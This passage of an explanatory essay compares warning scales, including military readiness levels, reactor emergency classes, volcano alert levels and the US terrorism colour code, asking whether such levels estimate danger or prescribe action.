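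Once a readiness level has become a signal, lowering it also sends a signal. On 25 October, Schlesinger asked whether he should lower the level. Kissinger told him to wait until midnight, because ending the alert right after the United Nations voted on the ceasefire would make the alert look like a pressure tactic.

A higher readiness level also leaves less margin for error. Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973) records that on the same day the alarm sounded at a bomber base in Michigan, and crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the command post called them back. Workmen had accidentally set off the alarm while working on another alarm at the base's softball field.

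Four years earlier, Nixon had raised readiness without any crisis between the superpowers. In October 1969 he secretly told the Pentagon to put nuclear forces on higher alert, and SAC eventually flew armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch. Burr and Kimball think he wanted to worry the Soviet Union into helping him end the Vietnam War, but State Department historians found "no definitive explanation" in the records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Moscow did not help with Vietnam, and may have found the alert pointless. Whatever his reason, Nixon raised American readiness when the danger of a Soviet attack had not risen, and raising a threat level in those circumstances would have been an error or a deception.

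Sometimes the same measure serves both readiness and signalling. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in a dispute over trimming a tree on the border. Only American forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3. The Air Force historian Jerome Martin told Smithsonian magazine that the change both prepared those forces for possible fighting and showed North Korea that the United States might act.

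### Reactor emergency classes

American nuclear power plants have four emergency classes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Emergency Management Agency set out the modern scheme in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island.

| Class | State of the plant | What people then do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined, but nobody expects a release that needs a response off the site | Plant staff get ready and inform the authorities |
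| Alert | Safety has or may have declined substantially; any release should be small | Emergency staff report to their posts |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will; dangerous doses should not reach beyond the site boundary | Monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation stand by |
| General emergency | The reactor core is melting or badly damaged, or soon will be, and dangerous doses may reach the public | The plant recommends evacuation or shelter |

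Operators determine which row applies from the plant's list of *emergency action levels*, which are preset readings or conditions that put it into a class. Some of these levels cover electrical power, which a reactor needs for cooling even after it has shut down. Under the industry guidance that American plants commonly follow, an operating reactor enters the lowest class if it loses all power from the grid for 15 minutes. The class is alert if only one source of power is left, site area emergency if the backup generators fail too, and general emergency if the power is unlikely to return before the plant's ability to cope runs out.

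The response then follows in steps, most of them with a time limit.

1. Instruments or staff show that the plant has reached an emergency action level. Under a rule that the commission adopted in 2011, the operator must be able to assess the situation and declare the class within 15 minutes.
2. The plant must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. It notifies the commission straight afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration.
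3. In a general emergency, the plant also recommends protective measures, such as evacuating people nearby and downwind. State or local officials decide whether to order them.
4. Sirens or other systems must be able to alert people within about ten miles. The design standard is about 15 minutes.

The class does not automatically trigger an evacuation. If each timed step took the maximum time allowed, residents would hear the warning about 45 minutes after the first reading, plus however long the officials took to decide.

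On 20 March 1990, a truck backed into a support for a power line at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and a reactor shut down for refuelling lost its power from the grid. One of its two backup generators was out of service for maintenance, and the other started and then stopped. Twenty minutes after the accident, the plant declared a site area emergency because the reactor had been without power from the grid or the generators for more than 15 minutes. Staff got the generator working after 36 minutes. By then the cooling water had warmed from about 32 to 58 degrees Celsius, and nothing radioactive had escaped.

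### Is a reactor class an estimate or an order?

By most of the four tests, a reactor class is an estimate. Suppose a broken gauge falsely indicates that cooling has failed, and the operator declares an emergency. Once staff find the fault, everyone can agree that the plant was never in the declared condition. The commission tracks how often plants classify emergencies correctly and on time in exercises and real events, which nobody could do for DEFCON levels. The class also stays the same if the county buys more buses and can evacuate people in half the time, since the reactor's condition hasn't changed.

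But the class also has features of a posture. The 1980 guidance gave each class a purpose as well as a description. An alert, for instance, is partly meant to have emergency staff at hand in case things get worse. The guidance set the boundaries between classes at the points where different people should start doing different things. A declaration also creates duties, and a plant that declares an emergency but fails to make the required phone calls has broken the rules, even if its staff read the instruments correctly.

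Industry guidance issued since the Vogtle emergency treats a complete loss of this kind of power at a reactor that is already cold as an alert, one class lower than Vogtle declared. A cold reactor heats up more slowly, so staff have longer to restore power. This fact about the hazard matters to the classification because it affects how urgently people must act.

Reactor classes are therefore a *combined scale*, whose levels both estimate a danger, starting from gauges, and prescribe actions. Their designers had advantages that few others have, because they knew the machine well, could list most of the ways it might fail, and could write and rehearse a response to each. Managers can also prepare without misstating the plant's condition. If a hurricane is approaching, they can bring in extra staff before any emergency action level has been reached.

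### Fukushima's rating

An earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. That evening the Japanese government ordered people within three kilometres to leave, and by the evening of 12 March it had extended the order to 20 kilometres. That same day, Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident 4 on INES, the international severity scale, where 4 means an accident with local consequences. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the highest level, on 12 April.

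The regulator raised the rating in April because it had a new estimate of the total radioactive material released, most of which had escaped in March, not because the plant had suddenly got worse. The estimate was roughly a tenth of the release from Chernobyl, but still far above the threshold for level 7. Such revisions are normal on a severity scale, but anyone who had waited for a 7 before evacuating would have left a month late. Treating the new rating as an alarm would also have given the impression that the danger was rising, when releases had already fallen.

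The government announced further evacuations on 11 April, for areas to the north-west, but it based them on the radiation dose residents would receive over a year if they stayed, not on the INES rating. The INES manual describes the scale as a way to tell the public how significant an event is, whereas operators must be able to declare an emergency class before anyone knows how much radioactive material has escaped.

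## Can an estimate avoid being an instruction?

In 2017 the volcanologist Paolo Papale argued that the boundaries between volcano alert levels, like those between reactor emergency classes, exist because of the responses tied to them, however the handbooks describe them. If he is right, even New Zealand's scale, which contains no advice, works as a set of instructions, and the scientists who choose a level are making decisions that someone else should make.

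Papale argues in four steps from the *separation of roles*, the principle that scientists judge the danger and accountable officials decide what to do about it.

1. Volcanoes change continuously, so nothing in nature corresponds to the steps between levels.
2. Dividing a volcano's behaviour into levels is useful only because people can attach actions to the levels.
3. Whoever changes a level therefore triggers actions, and so makes a decision on society's behalf.
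4. Scientists have no mandate to make such decisions, so they should publish probabilities instead.

Papale would still let officials define alert levels, such as one at which they close tourist trails because the chance of an eruption has passed 5 per cent. That level would be a preparedness posture, and the threat estimate would be the probability itself. He also makes an exception for cheap or urgent responses, such as steering an aircraft around volcanic ash, where he thinks simple levels from scientists work well enough.

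Much of the evidence for and against him comes from *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (Fearnley, 2011), a doctoral thesis on the five volcano observatories of the US Geological Survey (USGS). Between 2007 and 2009, Fearnley did 93 interviews at the observatories, which are in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii, Long Valley and Yellowstone. She interviewed scientists and people who use their warnings, including emergency managers, park managers, aviation officials and journalists, and she also sat in on meetings. The American scale runs from green through yellow and orange to red.

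### Steps in nature

Papale claims that nature has no steps, which is mostly true of the weeks before an eruption. Many scales define their levels with words such as "slight", "moderate" or "elevated", and no instrument can show where moderate unrest begins.

The start of an eruption is different because it is a sharp change. One manager in the American volcano programme told Fearnley that yellow and red were like off and on: "erupting, not erupting". New Zealand puts its boundary between levels 2 and 3 in the same place, and a geologist with no interest in anyone's response might well do the same. Other dangers also have sharp changes, such as a reactor losing power from the grid.

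Choosing a boundary between levels, even an arbitrary one, is separate from deciding which side of it a volcano is on. In 2015 New Zealand scientists published an index of volcanic unrest that runs from 0 to 4 and depends on ten measurable signs, such as earthquakes, swelling ground and gas. Whoever chose the thresholds may have had a response in mind, but a scientist who later applies them has little room to consider whether a road should close. Papale credits the index with removing much of the vagueness, but complains that it still gives a single number with no indication of its uncertainty. That complaint is fair, but it concerns how much people can learn from a level, not who makes the decision.

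### Attention and action

Papale himself mentions uses for levels that don't involve a specific action, such as conveying a message quickly and showing at a glance how many volcanoes in a region are restless. The interviews suggest that levels also serve to get people's attention. In *Volcano alert level systems*, Fearnley and Beaven (2018) report that both scientists and users mostly described a change of level as a flag, meaning "heads up, pay attention, something has changed". It prompted people to pick up the phone or read the bulletin to find what they needed for a decision.

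One could reply that paying attention is also an action, which would make it true that levels are useful only for triggering actions. But Papale's argument depends on those actions imposing real burdens on other people, as closing a ski resort does. A scientist doesn't need a mandate from voters to suggest that an emergency manager read a bulletin.

American volcano alert levels have practical consequences, though the scale contains no advice. When the aviation colour goes to orange or red, many airlines fly around the volcano, which takes extra fuel. Some emergency managers tie their plans to particular levels. Most of the observatories must also keep staff on watch around the clock at orange, so the scientists who choose that level add to their own workload and costs.

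### When scientists foresee the response

An estimate can trigger an action that someone else chose. If the law sets a fixed sentence for murder, a jury that convicts someone triggers the sentence, but legislators chose it. In the same way, a volcano alert level can trigger an evacuation under a plan that officials wrote.

Jurors who think a sentence too harsh sometimes acquit a person they believe is guilty. Scientists can be similarly tempted to let the consequences of an alert level affect which level they choose, as the votes on New Zealand's levels showed. In the United States, official documents say the level should depend only on the volcano's activity, but nearly every member of the volcano programme whom Fearnley interviewed said risk also played a part in choosing it.

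In 1997, for example, the scientist in charge at Long Valley in California was close to raising the level to yellow. A women's World Cup downhill race was due on Mammoth Mountain later that week, and cancelling it for nothing could have been devastating for the town. The scientist waited a few hours, and the unrest died down. Fearnley didn't think the race decided the matter, but the scientist admitted that such things "inevitably influence what you decide". In Alaska, some erupting volcanoes did not go to orange or red because they seemed to pose no significant risk to aircraft. A scientist in the Cascades said that a "burping" volcano might keep its colour if it affected nobody, but that the observatory would have to respond if a pilot reported the burp.

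A senior scientist in Alaska disagreed, insisting that if a volcano met the criteria for orange, it would go to orange whatever the economic effect on users. But Fearnley (2013), in *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level*, concluded that changes of level came from "a complex negotiation of perceived social and environmental risks". So choosing a level doesn't have to be a decision about the response, but in practice it often becomes one. When it does, anyone who sees only the colour can't tell whether a yellow volcano is quieter than an orange one or just further from a flight path.

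Scientists also have a legal reason to care about who decides. In April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Six days earlier, after months of tremors, members of a government risk commission met there. Bretton, Gottsmann and Christie (2018) recount in *Hazard communication by volcanologists* that six scientists and a government official later stood trial for involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors accused them of giving residents false reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals in 2015.

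The official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, was deputy head of the civil protection agency. Before the meeting, he had mistakenly told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. His conviction, which carried a suspended two-year sentence, was the only one that survived. The separation of roles therefore applies to officials who give scientific opinions as well as to scientists.

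### Who loses information when probabilities become levels

Publishing probabilities, as Papale proposes, has an advantage regardless of who has a mandate. People who stand to lose different amounts by acting or waiting should act at different probabilities. A level covers a range of probabilities, so it may not show whether the probability is high enough for a particular person to act.

Suppose a business would lose an amount *L* in a flood, and can avoid the whole loss by spending *C* on protection. If it protects itself, it pays *C* whether or not the flood comes. If it doesn't, it loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Protection is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which is the same as saying that

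*p* > *C* / *L*.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. Imperfect protection raises the required probability. If sandbags would save only half the loss, the business needs twice the probability to justify them.

Marzocchi and Woo applied this rule to volcanic evacuations in 2007, but using it requires officials to put a value on human lives. Bebbington and Zitikis (2016) extended the rule to account for the time an evacuation takes and for changes in the probability over time. They calculated that, for the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, their extension would have lowered the threshold by 13 per cent and moved the evacuation order six days earlier.

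Three businesses stand beside the invented river, each with 100 to lose. The campsite can tow away its caravans for 2, the shop can move its stock for 20, and the factory can shut down and seal its machines for 60. The hydrologists call the danger "low" both on days when the chance of a flood is 1 per cent and on days when it is 5 per cent.

| Business | Cost of protection | Acts above | Best choice at 1% | Best choice at 5% | Does "low" hide anything it needs? |
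|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campsite | 2 | 2% | Wait | Protect | Yes |
| Shop | 20 | 20% | Wait | Wait | No |
| Factory | 60 | 60% | Wait | Wait | No |

The shop and the factory lose nothing, because they would wait on both the 1 per cent and the 5 per cent days. The campsite has to treat all "low" days alike. If it always moves the caravans, it wastes 1 on each 1 per cent day, because moving costs 2 and waiting would have cost only 1 on average. If it never moves them, it wastes 3 on each 5 per cent day, because waiting costs 5 on average and moving would have cost 2.

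How much this matters depends on how common each kind of day is. If half the "low" days are at 5 per cent, the campsite does best by always moving the caravans, which wastes an average of 0.5 a day. The worst case is when a quarter of the "low" days are at 5 per cent. Both policies then cost an average of 2 a day, compared with 1.25 if the campsite knew the probabilities. Not knowing them adds 0.75 a day, more than a third of the total.

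A different level would leave a different business without the information it needs. If "medium" covered everything from 10 to 30 per cent, the campsite would always protect itself and the factory would always wait, so only the shop would need to know more. A user loses useful information only if their threshold lies inside the level. A scale that served all three businesses perfectly would need boundaries at 2, 20 and 60 per cent. A town with hundreds of businesses might need hundreds of boundaries, but one published probability would be enough for everybody.

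The same rule explains Papale's exception for aircraft. Diverting a plane costs very little compared with losing it, so an airline should divert even if the chance of meeting ash is small. If every warning colour stands for a probability above the airline's threshold for diverting, a percentage would not change what the pilot does. Papale says the same of remote volcanoes with few people nearby, where a precautionary evacuation costs little. But his exception is too narrow, because it covers only inexpensive responses, and a percentage is unnecessary whenever the user's threshold lies outside the level's range. The factory, for example, needs no percentage on "low" days, although its protection is expensive.

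Scientists may take the cost of a diversion into account even though it is low. Fearnley found that they knew about the airlines' fuel bills and wanted to be able to defend a decision to go to orange. Urgency is a better reason for the exception, because a pilot approaching an ash cloud has no time to interpret a range of probabilities.

### What probabilities don't solve

Giving a probability also involves choices, such as what period it covers. In February 2014 scientists held an exercise for Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area next to Naples, using invented monitoring data. As the data came in, they updated the probabilities in an event tree, whose branches cover whether there is unrest, whether magma is causing it, and whether it ends in an eruption. They estimated the chance of an eruption within one week. A city that needs a month to prepare a hospital would want a longer period, so scientists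 have to know something about the response before they can publish a useful number.

American scientists had other doubts about probabilities. Many approved of using event trees in a crisis, but one called the method "a fairly subjective expert opinion thing", and another complained that a single figure doesn't show users how uncertain it is. Papale proposes publishing a range or a full distribution instead. At a 2008 meeting that Fearnley attended, scientists discussed whether Mount St Helens could go from yellow to green. Each group of specialists presented its data, and after an open debate with no probability model, the scientist in charge kept the volcano at yellow for another month. The observatories usually described a best, a worst and a most likely case to the public.

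Users may also react to how a forecast is expressed. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether they would evacuate a hypothetical town based on an eruption forecast, and fewer chose to evacuate when the probability was given in words rather than numbers. This is a reason to prefer numbers if the words were making people underestimate the danger, but it also means that a scientist can influence the decision just by choosing how to express the forecast. Different audiences may need very different explanations of the same probability, according to *Scientific communication of uncertainty during volcanic emergencies*.

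Scientists who publish probabilities can still be tempted to think about the response. If they know that the mayor will evacuate at 5 per cent, choosing between 4 and 6 per cent could trouble them as much as choosing between yellow and orange. A long record of numerical forecasts is at least easier to check, because the odds are explicit. But for a volcano that erupts once a century, building that record would take a very long time unless scientists combined forecasts from many volcanoes.

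### Dialogue or a boundary

Fearnley and Beaven reply to Papale that scientists can't keep entirely to science when they communicate with people who must act. Warnings have to be relevant to users as well as scientifically credible, and both scientists and users have to see the process behind them as legitimate. Scientists can learn what is relevant only by talking to users.

The interviews showed that scientists thought a level described the volcano, while users took it as a measure of how urgently they needed to respond. A commercial pilot who was used to Alaskan warnings flew to Hawaii while Kilauea was at orange. He expected ash and a possible diversion, but landed without trouble and later found out that the volcano was erupting with only a small plume. Orange could mean either that a dangerous eruption was likely or that a harmless one was already under way.

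Users also wanted to hear about changes sooner. In 2004 a Forest Service employee in the Cascades watched state emergency managers and others discuss the wording of a statement when nobody had yet told people near the volcano that anything had changed. The employee called this dangerous, and later described the worry over three sentences as "silly". Some interviewees said that observatories hesitated to change the level because a change legally counted as a formal warning. Scientists could explain what they knew and how unsure they were by phone, since a call was not a formal warning.

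Fearnley and Beaven therefore recommend building trust through regular meetings, joint plans and other means, and advise against trying to "police" the line between scientists and users. They would also consider replacing the present levels with a scale of how urgent a message is and how much attention it deserves. Such a scale would be closer to a posture than an estimate, because the same unrest could deserve close attention from a park ranger and none from a distant farmer.

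Their evidence that the boundary is blurred is stronger than their evidence that it should be. The interviews covered one agency in one country and recorded what people said about their work. The researchers didn't compare places with a strict boundary to places without one, or measure whether dialogue made anyone safer. The interviews also revealed a risk of dialogue. Emergency managers sometimes asked scientists what they would do if they lived in the town, and a frank answer comes close to making the decision. Bretton and colleagues note that officials facing uncertainty may be tempted to shift some of their responsibility onto the experts.

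The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fearnley and Beaven accept that scientists should not decide non-scientific questions, and they share Papale's concern about the position that alert levels put scientists in. Papale wants scientists and officials to work together for years before a crisis so that they share a language. They still disagree about whether the costs of a response should affect the choice of level on the day. The Long Valley case is a good reason to think they shouldn't. Scientists and the town can agree beforehand on what yellow means and how the town will respond to it. If the scientists then also allow for a ski race when they choose the level, the town can't tell how much the cost of cancelling the race has already affected that choice, and may count the cost twice.

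### How many people receive the signal

In David Lewis's signalling game, with one sender and one receiver, a signal such as "orange" corresponds to both a state of the river and an act by the wardens. Philosophers have since looked for games in which a signal has only one of these two meanings.

Lewis suggested distinguishing reports from instructions by who deliberates. A signal is a report if the sender only describes the situation and the receiver has to work out what to do, and an instruction if the sender works out the response and the receiver just carries it out. If either description fits, the signal is neutral. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) turns this into a game in which each player must also choose whether to deliberate, and neither gets anything if the wrong one does.

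His animal examples show why urgency matters. When vervet monkeys hear a leopard alarm call, they run up a tree at once, so the call resembles an order. When they hear the snake call, they stand up and look around, and then have to decide what to do. California ground squirrels normally use one call for hawks and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the hawk call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a distant hawk. Their calls may therefore indicate how fast the listener must react, which is also how many users understood volcano levels.

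Applied to warnings, this test supports part of Papale's case. A scientist who considers the ski race before choosing yellow does some of the deliberating that the town should do, which makes yellow more like an order. But Kevin Zollman pointed out a weakness in the test in 2011. In Huttegger's game each signal still goes with exactly one state and one act, so someone who saw only the signals and the results could not tell a report from an order.

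Chen (2025) explains in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* that Zollman's solution was to add a second receiver. Imagine two flood wardens, Ann and Ben. If the north bank is in danger, Ann must go to the bridge and Ben to the school. If the south bank is in danger, they must swap. The dispatcher can get both wardens to the right places in two ways.

- She can send both wardens the same message, "north" or "south", and let each work out where to go. The message then identifies the state of the river, but it doesn't identify an act unless one also knows who received it.
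- She can send one warden "bridge" and the other "school". Each message then identifies an act, but "bridge" alone doesn't show which bank is in danger, because Ann gets it on some nights and Ben on others.

The first set of messages consists of assertions and the second of directives, and an observer can tell which is which. The game gives no reason to prefer either set. It shows only that reporting a state and directing an act can be distinct once the same state requires different acts from different people.

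A single receiver can be enough if she knows something that the sender doesn't. In Chen's game, each message has two parts, and the receiver can also see a fact hidden from the sender. Sometimes the message alone settles what she should do, and sometimes she must combine it with the hidden fact. In simulations, players sometimes learned to use one part of the message to show which case applied. This happened in about a third of the runs that ended in one of the game's best solutions. Chen accepts that one could also interpret that part of the message as just another description of the world.

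Some ordinary statements may both describe and instruct. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", the chair is describing the situation and also telling people that they may leave. Millikan (1995) calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She holds that a pure description is useful only to someone who can combine it with their own goals. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that her wider theory would make every representation both descriptive and directive, which would leave the category with little purpose. The objection matters less for warning levels, because we can check whether a particular user has any choice to make after hearing the level.

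Suppose the campsite is the only business on the river, and its costs never change. A scale with one boundary, at 2 per cent, is then enough. "Amber" always means both that the chance of a flood is above 2 per cent and that the owner should move the caravans, and the owner would gain nothing by separating the estimate from the instruction. If hydrologists choose the boundary, they have to know how much it costs to move the caravans, so the owner should approve their choice.

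Once the shop and the factory use the same scale as the campsite, "amber" can't be a sensible order for everyone. At a 5 per cent chance of flooding, the campsite should act and the others should wait. A single order would either close the factory for a flood that probably won't come or leave the caravans on the riverbank. The hydrologists can instead make "amber" a statement about the river, preferably with the percentage attached, and leave each business to apply its own threshold. Or someone with the authority can send each business its own order.

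## When one scale does both jobs

A single campsite on a river can use "amber" both as an estimate of danger and as an instruction to campers. In 2002 the United States introduced a terrorism scale that also did both, but for federal agencies, states, towns, private companies and the public. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) used a scale that measured how far a virus had spread, and governments had tied emergency plans and vaccine orders to it. Both scales had problems, and officials eventually replaced them.

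### The American colour code

In the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, officials at every level of government issued their own terrorism warnings. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, recounts that California's governor warned of a plot against the Golden Gate Bridge, and that one FBI warning put 18,000 police agencies on high alert for more than two months. Gordon Johndroe, who worked in the White House's new Office of Homeland Security, recalled that people couldn't tell whether the threat was greater this week than last, because "there was no baseline for people to understand what we were saying."

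The US colour code was both a threat estimate and a preparedness posture. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) set out five "Threat Conditions" and said that a higher condition meant a greater risk of attack. It also said that assigning a condition "shall prompt the implementation of an appropriate set of Protective Measures".

| Colour | Risk of attack | Some of the suggested measures |
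|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff and refine plans |
| Blue | General | Check emergency communications |
| Yellow | Significant | Watch critical locations more closely |
| Orange | High | Restrict access to threatened sites; consider cancelling public events |
| Red | Severe | Close public and government facilities; restrict transport |

Each colour added its measures to those of the colours below it. These measures were only suggestions, since every federal department had to write its own list, and the system was voluntary for states, cities and companies. Shapiro and Cohen (2007) report in *Color Bind* that the designers had looked at DEFCON, among other models, and expected agencies and local officials to spend a year working out what they would do at each colour. The Homeland Security Council, a committee of cabinet members and security chiefs, could then pick colours to get the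 actions it wanted. But the agencies had more pressing work and never wrote the protocols, so few people had defined what each colour was supposed to trigger.

The same officials also judged the danger and decided on the response. At first the Attorney General set the level, and later the Secretary of Homeland Security did, in consultation with the Council. *Homeland Security Advisory System* (Reese, 2005) lists the President's and Vice President's chiefs of staff among the Council's members. Britain's threat level comes from analysts independent of ministers, but the American level came from politicians who would have to answer for the response it triggered.

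### Going down in order to go up

On 7 February 2003 the government raised the level from yellow to orange, citing intelligence about possible al-Qaeda attacks on hotels and apartment buildings. On 27 February, with an invasion of Iraq approaching, it lowered the level back to yellow. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Risk of Terrorist Attack in U.S. Lowered One Level* (2003) attributed the decision to a review of the intelligence and the end of the Muslim Hajj pilgrimage, around which officials had feared an attack.

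An anonymous administration official gave reporters another reason. The government expected to raise the level when the war began, and the only level above orange was red. Shapiro and Cohen quote the official as saying that red meant shutting public facilities and "could create a real panic". Other reports from that week fit this account. CBS News noted that Attorney General John Ashcroft had said only days earlier that there were no plans to lower the level. Daily Alert's *U.S. Lowers Warning Level to "Yellow"* (2003), a digest of a New York Times story, adds that officials still saw alarming intelligence and thought the level would almost certainly return to orange before an invasion. The level returned to orange on 17 March.

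Both reasons may be true. The Hajj had passed without an attack, which was fair grounds for thinking that one particular plot had faded. But the anonymous official's reason makes no sense if the level is purely an estimate of risk. If a war makes the risk "high", the right level is orange, whatever the level was the day before. Lowering it first helps only if officials want a rise that people will notice, and want to avoid the closures that come with red. Officials also treated the level partly as a posture in their public statement, which said that the country was still at significant risk and that yellow was "only an indication that some of the extra protective measures" could be relaxed.

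The evidence for deliberate manoeuvring is one anonymous quotation and some suggestive timing. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, later confirmed that officials had argued about the level, though in the cases he described, other officials wanted to raise it and his department objected.

In July 2005, after bombs killed passengers on London's transport system, Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, raised the level for American public transport to orange while saying that there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. Under guidelines from 2003, the department was supposed to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of such an attack. Shapiro and Cohen conclude that the department was ignoring its own rules. But orange was defensible as an order, since extra guards on trains are a sensible precaution when bombers have just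 struck trains elsewhere. Chertoff could not use the colours to order that precaution without also seeming to make a claim about the intelligence.

### Widely known and seldom followed

The colours were easy to remember. In March 2003, 73 per cent of Americans could name the current level. In polls from around that time, 57 per cent thought the system gave useful information, but only 9 per cent said they had changed their daily routine because of it.

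The 9 per cent is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because most of the measures were for government agencies, and officials often told the public to carry on as usual. When the level went to orange in December 2003, officials advised people to go ahead with their holiday trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran the Partnership for Public Warning, told Congress that this left people wondering why a serious and credible threat called for no change in behaviour.

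The colours were also hard to interpret, because the directive defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack that would kill ten people, and a 1 in 50,000 chance of one that would kill 100,000. Each amounts to two expected deaths, so both could justify the same colour. But the more likely attack calls for more police in stations, while the less likely one calls for radiation detectors and hospital supplies. The American Psychological Association pointed out the problem within weeks of the launch and suggested stating probability and severity separately, so that yellow, for example, might mean a low probability of a very severe attack.

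Separating threat levels from readiness levels would not have solved every problem. Australia's four-level scale rated only the probability of an attack, and critics still complained that it was too general and did more to make people anxious than to stop terrorism.

Local officials also had to pay for their response to a national alert level. Reese cites a United States Conference of Mayors survey of 145 cities, in which security costs rose by about $70 million a week during heightened alerts. Rural communities with no obvious target found the alerts expensive and confusing. Some mayors decided for themselves whether a measure was worthwhile. When Ridge phoned Philadelphia's mayor to advise closing a street by Independence Hall, the mayor kept it open because of traffic and tourism.

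When local governments did act, they sometimes protected things that nobody in Washington had in mind. In one national exercise, a state decided to guard its bankruptcy courts at the red alert level because it thought the alert would damage the economy and force foreclosures, and that angry farmers might then attack the courts.

### The case that trust was the problem

Shapiro and Cohen accept most of these criticisms but explain the failure differently. The US federal government can't order states, cities or companies to take precautions during an alert, so it has to persuade them that precautions are worth the money. It can do this by sharing intelligence, which may expose sources, or by being trusted. In their view, the colour code relied on trust but had no way to build it.

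Their argument uses Bayes's rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert).

Suppose a police chief expects a major attack somewhere in the country in 10 of every 1,000 months, and thinks the government would raise the alert before 8 of those 10. If she also expects false alarms in 5 per cent of the 990 quiet months, there would be about 50 of them. The chance of an attack after an alert would then be 8 in about 58, or 14 per cent. If she comes to expect false alarms in 20 per cent of quiet months, that chance falls to 4 per cent.

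Her risk also depends on whether the attack would hit her own city. With 20 equally likely targets, her city's risk is 0.7 per cent if she trusts the alerts and 0.2 per cent if she doesn't. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution worth taking above 0.5 per cent makes sense only if she trusts them. But if the government names just two cities and hers is one of them, her city's risk is 2 per cent even if she distrusts the alerts, so she should take the precaution.

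Trust in alerts tends to decline even when they work. If an alert deters an attacker, the police chief sees no attack and may count the alert as a false alarm.

Behaviour changed much as this argument predicts. Police in Phoenix went onto twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but did nothing comparable for later ones. Cost may also explain the weaker local response, since the federal government paid only part of it, and only in some places. By August 2004, 40 per cent of Americans thought the level was raised wholly or partly for political reasons. President Bush's approval rating had risen by an average of about 3 per cent after increases, which gave people a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that anyone raised the level for that purpose.

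They proposed tying levels more closely to actions. Federal officials would negotiate with states, cities and companies over specific measures, such as doubling the guards at certain factories, and agree in advance on the kind of intelligence that would justify each. More expensive measures would need stronger evidence. In an emergency, the government could order a colour for one region, plus measures A, B and C. A factory owner who had helped write the rules could tell from the measures how serious the intelligence was without seeing it. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Bruce Schneier similarly complained that the colours were useless because, unlike DEFCON levels, they had no particular procedures attached.

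This is a serious objection to blaming the combination of estimate and posture. Reactor emergency classes also combine the two, and they have clear criteria and rehearsed responses. But a reactor has gauges, whereas officials would have to keep much of the evidence for a terrorism alert secret, even under negotiated rules. Attaching fixed closures to red would also have made red harder to declare, which was already the difficulty in February 2003. Shapiro and Cohen partly avoid this problem by attaching only cheap, commonsense steps to the colours and letting officials choose the expensive measures separately. Their proposal, which nobody tried on a national scale, therefore ties action more closely to evidence but less closely to colour.

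### Stuck at yellow

The national level was always yellow or orange, two of the scale's five colours. Red was used only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there broke up a plot.

In 2009 Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, gave a task force 60 days to review the system (Government Executive, *Task force proposes new three-level alert system*, 2009). The task force was less critical of it than Shapiro and Cohen had been. According to its executive summary, reprinted by Security Debrief, the system had worked reasonably well for governments and companies, which used the colours to plan, but had communicated poorly with the public. The members split evenly on whether to keep the colours.

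They agreed that the level went up more easily than it came down. An official who lowers it just before an attack will be blamed, while leaving it up carries little risk for that official. The task force wanted "guarded" to be the normal level and any higher level to lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.

A permanent level conveys little, as a member of the council that received the report showed. In the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Harold Schaitberger said he believed New York and Washington had been in "a permanent orange" since 2001. The chairman replied that he thought most of the country was at yellow and the aircraft industry at orange. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page still listed the airlines at orange in November 2010.

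The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded system in April 2011 and has no standing level. The department issues a detailed alert when it learns of a specific or credible threat, and City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* explains that each alert must state whether the threat is "elevated" or "imminent". The department had issued no alerts by May 2015, and Grossman judged the new system to be as broken as the old one.

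At the end of 2015 the Department of Homeland Security added bulletins, which describe general dangers and don't require a specific threat. Since then, it has used the system publicly mostly to issue bulletins. Its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued on 22 June, warned of a "heightened threat environment" because of the conflict with Iran and expired three months later. The accompanying press release, *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025), said there were no specific credible threats. When the United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026, HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) complained on the second day that the department had still issued no alert.

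Expiry dates make it easier to end a warning, since nobody has to announce that the danger has passed. But officials can renew a bulletin for the same reasons they once kept the level at yellow. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* describes the seventh bulletin since January 2021, which replaced one about to expire and warned of a "continued heightened threat environment".

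### What the pandemic phases measured

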